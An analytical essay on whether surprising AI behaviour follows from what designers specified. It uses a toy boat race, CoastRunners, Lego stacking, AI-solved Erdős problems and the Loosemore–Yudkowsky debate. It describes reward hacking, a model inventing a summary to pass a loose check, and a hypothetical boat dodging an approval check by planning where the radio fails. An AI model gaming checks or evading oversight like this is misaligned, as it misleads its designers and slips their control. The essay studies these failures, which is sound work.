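# Whether surprising AI behaviour was already implied by what its designers wrote

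## What it means for a specification to imply behaviour

Artificial intelligence systems sometimes surprise the people who built them. One explanation is that the behaviour followed from the objective or rules the designers wrote, and they had not worked out all the consequences. Other possible explanations are that nobody could have worked out the consequences, that the designers lacked some fact about the world, that training produced something the written objective did not settle, or that the designers had never decided what they wanted. Choosing among these explanations requires a clear idea of what it means for an objective or a rule to imply a behaviour, which a simple invented boat race can illustrate.

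A boat starts beside a buoy. The buoy is worth 1 point and reappears every 4 steps, so a boat that circles beside it collects a point at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on. The finish line is 20 steps from the buoy. Reaching it earns 10 points and ends the run, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. The boat's total points are its reward, the number a system receives for what it does and that training or planning tries to make large.

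A boat earns more by circling for 80 steps and then racing to the finish than by doing either alone. Racing straight to the finish earns 10 points and circling until time runs out earns 25, so a designer who compared only those two plans would predict a boat that never finishes. Circling for 80 steps earns 20 points from the buoy and leaves exactly the 20 steps needed to reach the line, which earns another 10. In general, a boat that makes *n* loops and then races earns *n* + 10, provided that 4*n* + 20 is no more than 100. The largest *n* that fits is 20, because with one more loop the boat is still 4 steps short of the line when the run ends.

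| Plan | Points from the buoy | Points from the finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at once | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Circle throughout | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Circle for 80 steps, then race | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Circle for 84 steps, then race | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The description of the race contains every number in this table. Someone who compares only the two obvious plans adds correctly but reaches the wrong answer, because they leave out every plan that mixes the two. They also wrongly conclude that the boat won't finish. The best plan crosses the line at the last possible moment, so a designer who later checked only whether boats finish would see no problem.

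The example simplifies a real case. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, but the game gives no points directly for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The AI agent they trained found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire and collided with others, the agent scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players.

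In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the rewards for targets as shaping rewards, which designers give along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version of that condition, the designers assign each position a value and make the shaping reward for each move equal to the change in value, so the rewards along any path that returns to its starting point add up to zero. The invented buoy fails this condition because every loop around it earns a point.

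### Programs and objectives

Designers can determine what a boat does by writing a program that gives its next move in every situation. Or they can write an objective, which only ranks outcomes, and leave the method to a planner that searches possible courses of action or to a training process that adjusts a system until it scores well. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call the second approach "define-optimize", in which people state an objective that captures what they want and then use optimisation to find the behaviour that scores best on it.

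For a program, "implied" has a plain meaning. The software engineer Michael Jackson observed in *The meaning of requirements* (1997) that when a manual says an instruction copies a value from one register to another, programmers can rely on it without doubting the terms or the truth of the statement. We can work out what a program implies by starting from the initial situation, applying the instructions, applying the facts about how the environment responds, and repeating. Suppose the boat's only rule is to head for whichever reward it can collect soonest. From the buoy, the next point is 4 steps away and the finish is 20 steps away. The rule therefore implies that the boat circles for the whole run and collects 25 points, even though it does not mention circling.

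An objective ranks outcomes but does not by itself imply any behaviour. The rewards in the boat race imply that 30 is better than 25 and that 25 is better than 10. Predicting what the boat will do also requires a premise about what chooses its course and how thoroughly it searches. Given the same race and objective, a planner that examines every course of action up to step 100 will choose the plan worth 30. A planner that searches only 10 steps ahead cannot find the finish line from the buoy, so it keeps circling and ends with 25. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that when a learning algorithm's objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses that solution and stays closer to what the designers wanted.

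Even with a perfect planner, a specification may not determine behaviour, because two courses of action can earn the same reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat race on a small grid. The boat gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point with every step. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile therefore earns a net point every two steps, and driving around the track earns the same on average. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures net clockwise progress and so favours driving around the track.

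Training can still favour one of two behaviours that the reward ranks equally. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on the visible reward in this environment discovers the back-and-forth exploit by itself. The researchers had to train on the hidden score to get well-behaved boats. Something other than the ranking of outcomes must have led the agent to the exploit, perhaps that a learner trying random moves will find a two-cell loop long before it completes a lap.

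### Narrow and wide senses of "specification"

A specification is what designers write down to determine a system's behaviour. In the narrow sense, it is the objective or the rules. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use the word in roughly this sense, treating specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want, mainly through an objective function. They set aside other parts of the design process.

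Kenton and colleagues use "specification" much more widely. For a system that learns from reward, they count the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm as parts of the specification, and they also discuss mistakes in the choice of data. One of their examples shows why this wide sense is useful. People can interrupt an agent, and its designers want it to learn a policy that ignores the possibility of interruption. (A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which a system chooses its action in each situation.) Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, arrives at such a policy, but SARSA, another standard algorithm, does not. Designers who pick SARSA by accident have made a mistake in the wide specification, even if the reward function contains no error.

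In the boat race, the narrow specification is the two rewards and the rule that the run ends at the finish. The wide specification adds the position and timing of the buoy, the limit of 100 steps, and whatever planner or training method chooses the boat's course. The wide specification may imply behaviour that the narrow one does not.

Following work by Ortega and Maini in 2018, Kenton and colleagues distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, from the design specification, which is what the designer implements. They call the gap between the two misspecification. Rudner and Toner illustrate the distinction with a robot that has to carry a mug. The ideal specification is that the robot delivers the mug within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other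 objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Rudner and Toner add a further term, the revealed specification, for what the robot does once it is in use.

For the boat, the ideal specification might be "finish as soon as possible". The design specification is the reward scheme, and the revealed specification is to circle for 80 steps and then head for the finish line. But the ideal specification is a hypothetical text. Leike and colleagues could write down their hidden score because they invented the race. In real applications, they note, such a score is only implicit in the behaviour the designer wants, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it. "Intended outcome" is therefore a safer term for what the designers wanted the system to bring about, whether or not they wrote it down.

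### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Many people call specification gaming "reward hacking", and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists several other near-synonyms, including "reward gaming" and "proxy gaming". According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), some researchers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation.

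Their working definition differs slightly from the older one. They count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. The difference matters when a system receives more than one kind of instruction. In one of their tests, a language model has to complete a set of tasks, each described in a separate file, one of which is empty. The prompt tells the model that a program will check loosely whether every task has an answer in the right format. Some models invent a summary of an article that does not exist. This passes the check, but it is hard to say that it fulfils the request. Anyone who claims that "the specification" implied the invented summary therefore has to say whether they mean the request, the check or both.

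Unwanted behaviour can be a failure of capability rather than gaming. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models the gridworld boat race as text, without describing the objective or the rewards. GPT-5-mini drifted into stepping back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps. Çağatan and Zhao treat the loop as an exploit, but it did not score highly even on the flawed measure. GPT-5-mini's visible reward averaged only 9.43, against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. GPT-5-mini remained well behind on the hidden score when given more computation for reasoning, which Çağatan and Zhao take as evidence of a stable tendency. That is a fair reading, but the result could also reflect a stable inability. Hadshar similarly reports that it is a matter of judgment whether the falsehoods language models produce are specification gaming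 or simple failures of capability.

### The question stated exactly

Software engineers have long had a notation for what follows from a design. Jackson writes E, S ⊢ R, where E describes the environment, S is the specification of the machine, R is the customer's requirement, and ⊢ means that the right side can be deduced from the left. He says the deduction must be possible "with no further knowledge of the environment". Zave and Jackson developed the idea further in a 1997 paper, which Zave describes as a framework for the relationships among requirements, specifications and domain knowledge. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives their formula as K, S ⊢ R, where K stands for assumptions about the domain.

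Jackson's example of a lift shows how such a deduction works. A sensor at each floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. The controller runs the motor until the sensor comes on, then switches the motor off, after which a rising car travels another 8 inches. If the controller reacts at once, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The controller's instructions don't contain this figure, and it follows from them only when they are combined with the sensor's range and the 8 inches of travel.

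Requirements engineers use this form of reasoning to show that a design will deliver something they want. Explaining a surprise requires putting the behaviour that occurred on the right-hand side instead, because a proof that the requirement holds may reveal little about anything else. For example, a designer could prove that the best plan in the boat race reaches the finish without learning anything about the 80 steps before it.

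Let S be the specification, K the facts the designers knew and B the behaviour. If chance plays a part, B is a probability distribution over possible runs. In the simplest case, B follows logically from S and K (S, K ⊢ B). The behaviour is then implied, whether or not anyone has worked it out. If the designers did not derive it, it is an overlooked consequence. The boat race is an example, as long as K includes the fact that a planner will search every course of action and choose the one with the highest total.

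Alternatively, S and K may imply B only when combined with a further fact W that the designers did not know. If they did not know that the buoy reappears, its reappearance would be W. K contains only truths, so it excludes a mistaken belief that the buoy appears once. Real cases can be hard to classify. OpenAI's researchers evidently made a wrong assumption about CoastRunners, but it is unclear from their account whether they knew where the targets were and failed to draw the conclusion, or had never looked.

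S, read narrowly, may leave B open even when every fact about the environment is known. In the gridworld tie, for example, complete knowledge of the board and the rewards does not determine whether the boat loops or laps. Whether S implies B then depends on which of the two senses of "specification" is used. If S includes the training program, the data, the starting values and the source of random numbers, then a training run on a computer that behaves predictably is itself a program, and S implies the result much as the lift's controller implies the quarter of an inch. In this very wide sense, almost any behaviour of a trained system in a known environment was "already implied". But we learn little from this about what the designers could have noticed, since the only way to find out what such a program implies may be to run it.

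Whether B is contrary to the designers' aims is a separate question that may have no settled answer. A boat that circles for 80 steps and then finishes has gamed the specification if its designers wanted a fast finish. It has found the ideal solution if they wanted as many buoys as possible before the finish. If they never considered the choice, neither description is clearly right. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37, which astonished human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo to win, at the other. They say there is no objective way to distinguish between the two types of solution.

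The view that designers overlooked something requires that S and K imply B. So does the view that nobody could have foreseen the result, which denies only that anyone could have completed the derivation. The view that designers lacked facts depends on W. The view that training is responsible requires that S, in the narrow sense, leaves B open. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues that a trained system can pursue an unwanted goal even when its specification is correct. The view that the designers' aims were never settled is compatible with any of these relations, because it is about whether B went against what they wanted.

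## The case that surprise comes from what designers overlooked

People have blamed surprising results on unfinished thinking for as long as they have written about computing machines. They argue that a machine only carries out what its designers wrote, in surroundings the designers knew, so its behaviour follows from the specification and the facts about those surroundings (S, K ⊢ B, in the notation above). On this view, anyone who reasoned far enough from these would have predicted the behaviour, and designers who are surprised must have stopped reasoning too soon. The argument is strongest when "specification" is used in its wide sense, which includes the planner.

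A small change to the boat race shows how easily designers can stop checking too soon. Suppose they learn that circling until time runs out beats racing at once, so they add a rule that buoy points count only if the boat finishes. Circling the whole time now earns nothing, and the designers conclude that they have made circling pointless. But a boat that circles for 80 steps and then races still earns 30 points, against 10 for racing at once. The designers knew everything that the planner used, but they checked only the plan that had worried them. With the same arithmetic, they could have found a better remedy, which is to deduct more than a quarter of a point per step so that each loop loses more points than it gains.

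### Lovelace, Turing and Samuel

Ada Lovelace stated the argument's main premise in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) quotes her as writing that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark is about where results come from, not how much of a result the person giving the orders can foresee.

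Turing separately considers the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replies that machines surprise him often. He blames himself, because he does too little calculation to know what to expect, or calculates in a hurry and takes risks. For example, he might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit is the same as at another, and forget the assumption by the time he has done the experiment. If the circuit's design fixes both voltages, he has overlooked a consequence of something he knew, but if the difference comes from a worn component, he lacked a fact that more calculation would not have supplied.

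According to Turing, people who think that machines cannot surprise us assume that a mind which learns a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Philosophers call this idealised ability logical omniscience. Turing considers the assumption useful in many circumstances but false, and he adds that people who forget it is false come to see no merit in merely working out consequences.

Ten years later Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a draughts program that learned from experience, gave a similar account of how machines produce their results when he replied to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) had warned that learning machines might develop strategies that baffle their programmers. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of Samuel's reply, which appeared in the journal *Science*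 that September. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified.

Turing and Samuel could agree about how the boat comes to circle for 80 steps, but they draw opposite conclusions from such cases. Samuel finds the mechanism reassuring. In the abstract of a later article, *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he calls the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, written after Wiener's death, he refers to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". Turing concludes that working out consequences is real work, which people often do badly and a machine may do first.

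Samuel's conclusion assumes that programmers know what they have put in, which his account of the mechanism does not show, and Turing's confession is evidence against it. The term "subsidiary intentions" makes it easy to miss the difference between what designers intend and what follows from their rules. In the amended boat race, the 80 steps of circling follow from the rewards by rules that the designers specified, so Samuel would have to count them among the designers' subsidiary intentions. But the designers wanted a fast finish and thought they had ruled circling out. A person can intend something without intending everything that follows from it. Samuel may still be right about responsibility, because the designers, not the boat, wrote the rules, but that gives us no reason to expect the boat's behaviour to be harmless.

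### A mathematical problem that was easier than it looked

If overlooked consequences explain surprises anywhere, they should do so in pure mathematics, where answers depend only on definitions and logic, not on facts about the world. Automated provers now make it possible to test this. Someone writes a mathematical statement, which serves as the specification, in a formal language such as Lean. A prover searches for a proof, and a program called a proof assistant checks step by step whether it proves the statement. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof can pass this check even if the formal statement misrepresents the informal problem.

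In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a theorem prover made by Harmonic, to solve a Paul Erdős problem that had apparently been open for almost thirty years. It is number 124 in an online catalogue run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

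Problem 124 starts with a list of different bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. A solver may take from each base one number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1, meaning a sum of different powers of the base. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding numbers taken this way. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 100 is 81 + 3 from base 3, plus 16 from base 4 and 0 from base 7.

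Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* sets out two versions of this question. In the version that Aristotle solved, 1 counts as a power of every base, since any base raised to the power 0 is 1. This allows a short proof by a standard result called Brown's criterion. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list of available powers in order of size, including repeats, begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Sums of the 1s give every whole number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends the range to 6, adding the 4 extends it to 10, and the next three powers extend it to 17, 26 and 42. In general, if the powers so far make every number from 0 to *T*, a new power *x* also makes every number from *x* to *T* + *x*, which leaves no gap as long as *x* is at most *T* + 1.

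The condition on the fractions ensures that no gap appears. Suppose *x* is the next power on the list. For each base *d*, the smallest unused power, *d*ᵐ, is at least *x*. The powers of *d* already used run from 1 to *d*ᵐ⁻¹ and add up to (*d*ᵐ − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding these amounts for all the bases gives *T*, which is therefore at least (*x* − 1) times the sum of the fractions. That sum is at least 1, so *T* is at least *x* − 1. The solver can therefore make every whole number, including the small ones.

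*Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996) contains the other version, which is harder because it excludes the smallest powers. The solver can use only powers from *d*ᵏ upwards, where *k* is at least 1, so the 1s are no longer available. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and *k* = 1, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no selection adds up to 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. A few small gaps do not matter, since the question concerns only sufficiently large numbers. But the calculation above now shows only that the earlier powers add up to at least *x* − 4, which is not enough to prove that the gaps eventually stop.

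Because it excludes the 1s, the harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor greater than 1. Bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the requirement on the fractions, but all their powers from the first upwards are even, so no sum of them can be odd. The easier version does not need this condition, because adding a 1 makes an even total odd.

In an online discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom said that Erdős had posed the easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, and that Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He considered the solved problem to be at the level of a mathematical competition and doubted that many people had thought seriously about it. The problem's statement and ordinary arithmetic had implied the answer since 1997, so no facts were missing, and the short proof suggests that the problem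 stayed open because people neglected it rather than because it was difficult.

It is less clear what Erdős himself overlooked. Bloom suggests that he may have known the easy argument, had the harder problem in mind and miswritten it in 1997, though Bloom calls this "pure speculation". Bloom also finds it strange that the easy argument is not in the 1996 paper, which he takes as weak evidence that its four authors had missed it. Erdős needed to reread his text if he miswrote the problem, or to calculate further if he meant what he wrote. The designers of a machine can make either mistake, and in both cases the unexpected result follows from what they wrote.

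In another case, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*) gave their proving agent a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem was to determine whether two collections of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers numerically found a candidate counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

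The same agent exposed an ambiguity in Erdős's problem 125, which asks whether a certain set of whole numbers has positive density. The natural density of a set is the proportion of the first *N* whole numbers that belong to it, in the limit as *N* grows. If this proportion never settles, the set has no natural density, so a solver who reads "density" this way can answer no by proving just that. Lower density exists for every set and is positive if the proportion eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. After the agent found a proof for natural density, the problem's interpretation changed to lower density, and the agent solved that version too. Each answer followed logically from its reading of the problem, but neither proof could show which reading Erdős had wanted.

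*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports on mistakes of this kind in the collection of 7,559 Lean statements from which Alexeev took problem 124. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. They distinguish errors in translating a clear and accurate text, errors caused by missing detail in an accurate text, and errors in the source itself. Two kinds of translation error account for 83 percent of the corrections. So in most of these cases, the intended statement was already written in ordinary mathematical language, and the person who formalised it failed to reproduce it.

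Erdős's problem 978 left out a necessary condition. It asks whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by any prime raised to the power *k* − 2. If some prime raised to that power divides every value of *f*, the answer is trivially no. A human reader would assume that Erdős meant to exclude such polynomials, but a formal statement has to exclude them explicitly, and repeated attempts to write one led to a corrected version of the original problem.

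The 291 corrections are not a representative sample of mistakes, because people notice some kinds more readily than others. When the researchers audited one set of 100 statements after its release, they found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Only 3 of these were weaker than intended, while 4 were impossible to prove as written and the other 7 were at least as hard as intended. People investigate when a prover surprises them by succeeding on a statement that is too weak, but when it fails on an impossible one, they may assume the problem is just hard. Designers who look for overlooked consequences only after a surprise will likewise miss those that resemble ordinary failure.

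### Whether a capable machine would correct its makers' mistake

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have applied the same explanation to machines that nobody has yet built. In a 2013 list of questions and answers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser warned that even a machine designed to be benevolent could go wrong if it discovered "implications of its decision criteria unanticipated by its designers". A superintelligent machine programmed to maximise human happiness might rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, because that would be easier than building a world that satisfies them as they are. Like the planner in the boat race, Muehlhauser's machine finds a better-scoring plan that its designers had never considered.

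In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) quotes this warning and argues that it is incoherent. He says that if a person seriously proposed to make humanity happy by putting everyone in bottles, we would question their sanity, yet Muehlhauser calls a machine that reaches the same conclusion superintelligent. He adds that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts may not correspond clearly to anything in the world, its probability estimates may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short.

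Suppose the programmers object to the plan, telling the machine that a design error has led it to a conclusion that conflicts with their intentions. Loosemore thinks the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care", which it could do only if it were built to treat its own conclusions as beyond question. He calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Such a machine would also know that it makes mistakes, which contradicts the doctrine. He expects it to resolve the contradiction by redesigning itself to take more account of context.

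Loosemore's critics accept that the machine would answer "I don't care" but deny that this involves a contradiction. Rob Bensinger had made the point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*: a machine can understand an intention without using it to decide what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a similar answer to Bill Hibbard, who argued that a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy would be intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. In a reply that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky said that people imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine", an agent that receives its code as a set of instructions and may reinterpret them. He held that no such separate agent exists, because the code itself determines what the machine prefers.

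Suppose the boat carries an accurate note explaining that its designers want a fast finish. A planner that can use the note will predict that they would dislike 80 steps of circling. If it still chooses by total points alone, it will circle anyway, because the note does not change any plan's score. Its predictions that circling before the race earns 30 points and that its designers would object are both correct. Loosemore's reasons for self-doubt are reasons to check such predictions, and checking them would not reveal a mistake.

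His objection has more force against a machine whose goal is a sentence it must interpret. A machine told to maximise "happiness" has to work out what the word covers, and evidence of what its makers meant is relevant. If the machine treats the sentence as an imperfect report of what they wanted, their horror at the jars shows that it has misread them, and Loosemore's machine would correct itself. But it would do so because its designers had made their intentions part of its criterion, which the machine's intelligence alone does not guarantee. A designer can instead supply a formula or a trained classifier whose output is a number to increase, which leaves the machine no sentence to interpret.

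Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether designers could solve the problem by adding code that makes the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky thinks such code is a very good idea, but warns that a machine instructed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would do that without consulting them first.

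Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to have different kinds of check in mind. Suppose the boat must radio its plan to the designers, who deduct 25 points if they object. Circling and then racing now earns 5 points, so racing at once is better. But if the radio does not work beside the buoy, a boat that sends its plan from there will never receive an objection and can still earn 30. Yudkowsky's warning fits this design, in which the check is one more term in the score. The designers could instead write a program that keeps the engine off until they approve a plan. Loosemore's question is then a good one, since the boat cannot move to where the radio fails without their permission. But the designers could still repeat their old mistake by approving a plan described as "finish with the highest possible total" without working out what it involves.

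Loosemore traces the alarming scenarios to a design he calls "Canonical Logical AI", which stores its goals as explicit statements and acts to maximise a calculated measure of how desirable each outcome is. He contrasts it with "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", in which many weak constraints act together and no single goal statement can make the whole system fail. He notes that nobody has built a logical system with general human-level ability, while the world's roughly seven billion people are all examples of the swarm type.

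But Loosemore's own example counts against him. A tax adviser may understand what a legislature meant a tax relief to do and still use it for something else. People often respect one another's intentions because they have reasons to, and a mind built from many weak constraints does not automatically have those reasons. Loosemore also does not show why a machine of the logical type would choose to redesign itself. If the points-maximising boat could change its goal to finishing fast, it would compare the 10 points it would then earn with the 30 available now and leave its goal unchanged.

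How dangerous an overlooked consequence would be depends on whether designers can get a machine to act on their intentions, and not only on what they managed to write down. If they can, a more capable machine will be better at noticing where their instructions fall short of what they wanted. Otherwise, a more capable machine can search more of the plans that the designers never examined.

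## The case that implied behaviour can be impossible to foresee

A designer can know all the rules and relevant facts, reason carefully, and still be unable to work out what a machine will do. The rules and facts imply the behaviour, but nobody could have derived it, or at least not in time to act on it.

Wiener mainly worried that people would understand their machines too late. He rejected the popular opinion, which Samuel later defended against him, that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but said that this could be long after the machine has finished its task, perhaps generations later. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. An off switch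 likewise does not help people who learn too late that they should have pressed it.

Wiener's best evidence came from draughts programs that IBM had developed. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the value of the pieces or their freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games and look for the weights that best fit the ones it won. According to Wiener, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours.

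If a programmer could predict every move his program would make, he could play as well as it does by making those moves himself. A programmer who keeps losing to his program therefore cannot have foreseen its play. But he can foresee that it will obey the rules and probably beat him. Wiener reports that the programs were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy at every stage, although a nearly empty board calls for a different one. People could understand what kind of mistake the programs would make without being able to predict their moves.

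In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996) says we can predict a system's behaviour without knowing how it works. Economists can often predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales tax, even if they know little about how the firm makes decisions. Such predictions are less reliable when a task strains the system. For example, we learn about a bridge's materials only when someone overloads it. Until then, it behaves like a level surface. So anyone who claims that nobody could have foreseen a machine's behaviour has to say whether they mean every step or only some feature of the result.

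### How deduction can tell us something new

Simon accepts the common sayings that a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it and that a computer can do only what its programmers tell it to do. But he argues that a computer can still teach us something. All correct reasoning is a system of tautologies, he writes, but "only God can make direct use of that fact". Even when our premises are correct, we may find it very hard to discover what they imply.

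He gives weather forecasting as an example. In his simplified account, scientists already know the equations that govern each small region of the atmosphere, and need a computer only to work out how a vast number of variables interact. Real forecasts also depend on measurements, so a bad one may result from missing data. He finds the same difficulty in engineering, where designers often know the laws that govern each component but have trouble predicting what the components will do together.

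Standard theories of knowledge rule out this difficulty. In these theories, a person knows whatever is true in every situation that her information leaves open. Anything that follows from what she knows is also true in all those situations, so she counts as knowing it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives part of this idea as principle K, under which someone who knows that one statement implies another, and knows the first, also knows the second. By this standard, a designer who knows the rules of the original boat race already knows that the best plan earns 30 points.

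We therefore need a theory of people who are not logically omniscient. Rasmussen (2015) points out in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* that the theory must not make them hopeless at logic either, because real people do draw many of the conclusions available to them. Even when a conclusion follows by a chain of easy steps, failing to foresee it is not always an oversight. The chain may have more steps than anyone could complete, and at each point there may be many easy steps to choose from, most of which lead nowhere useful.

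The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called a related puzzle the "scandal of deduction", which D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) explain in *The enduring scandal of deduction*. If we measure the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out, the conclusion of a valid argument seems to contain no new information, because the premises have already ruled out everything it rules out. Hintikka imagined a clever student asking, "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?"

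Carl Hempel answered that the conclusion is new only psychologically, because we had not noticed that the premises contained it. Hintikka wanted a more objective answer, so he distinguished depth information from surface information. Depth information is what the premises rule out, whether or not anyone can compute it, and deduction never adds to it. Surface information is what we can compute, and deduction can increase it. But his distinction makes no difference in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". He regarded propositional reasoning as trivial because a mechanical method always gives the answer.

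D'Agostino and Floridi object that a mechanical method can be far too slow to use. Suppose a boat turns north if the buoy's light is on, and also turns north if the light is off. To conclude that it turns north, we have to suppose that the light is on, then suppose that it is off, and see that the boat turns north either way. Neither supposition is in the premises, so they call them "virtual information". One light requires two cases, but checking every combination of 40 lights requires about 1.1 trillion. They propose a series of logics that allow suppositions to be nested more and more deeply. Each logic has a practical method for finding its conclusions, but the methods take more computation as the series approaches ordinary logic. We can then say both that the premises contained a conclusion and that deriving it took a definite amount of work.

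### Changing a prediction by thought alone

Someone who has not finished a derivation may still have reasons to think one answer more likely than another. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons we might be unsure of the output of a computer whose program we know. The input may depend on a coin toss we did not see, in which case we have to look at the coin. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, in which case we can learn the answer by thinking. Ordinary probability theory deals only with the first kind of uncertainty, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, including the digits of π.

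The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950, and later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. For example, suppose a boat's program makes it turn left at a fork if 1,003 is prime, and right otherwise. A designer who has not done the calculation knows that about one number in seven near 1,000 is prime, so she gives a left turn a probability of 14 percent. Then she notices that 1,003 is odd. The probability doubles, because all primes of this size are odd but only half of all numbers are. Each further check that fails to find a factor raises it again.

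| What the designer has worked out | Probability that the boat turns left |
|---|---|
| Only the rough size of the number | 14% |
| It is odd | 29% |
| 3 and 5 do not divide it | 54% |
| 7, 11 and 13 do not divide it | 75% |
| It equals 17 × 59 | 0% |

The program implied a right turn from the beginning, but each of the designer's estimates in the table was reasonable when she made it, including the 75 percent just before she found the answer.

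Garrabrant and colleagues turn this idea into a theory. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. While a slow process of deduction proves theorems, traders try to profit from prices that look wrong. Roughly, a reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this condition. If nobody can find a quick way to predict distant digits of π, for example, the algorithm comes to give each digit a probability of about 10 percent.

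They call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. Still, the theory makes it harder to argue that designers who could not derive a behaviour could not have expected it. The designer in the example could have prepared for both turns before she knew which one the boat would take.

### Questions that no general procedure can answer

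Some questions about programs are undecidable, which means that no single procedure can answer them correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. We could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if run on its own text. If the checker answers yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if it answers no, the contrary program stops at once. When we run the contrary program on its own text, either answer is wrong, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

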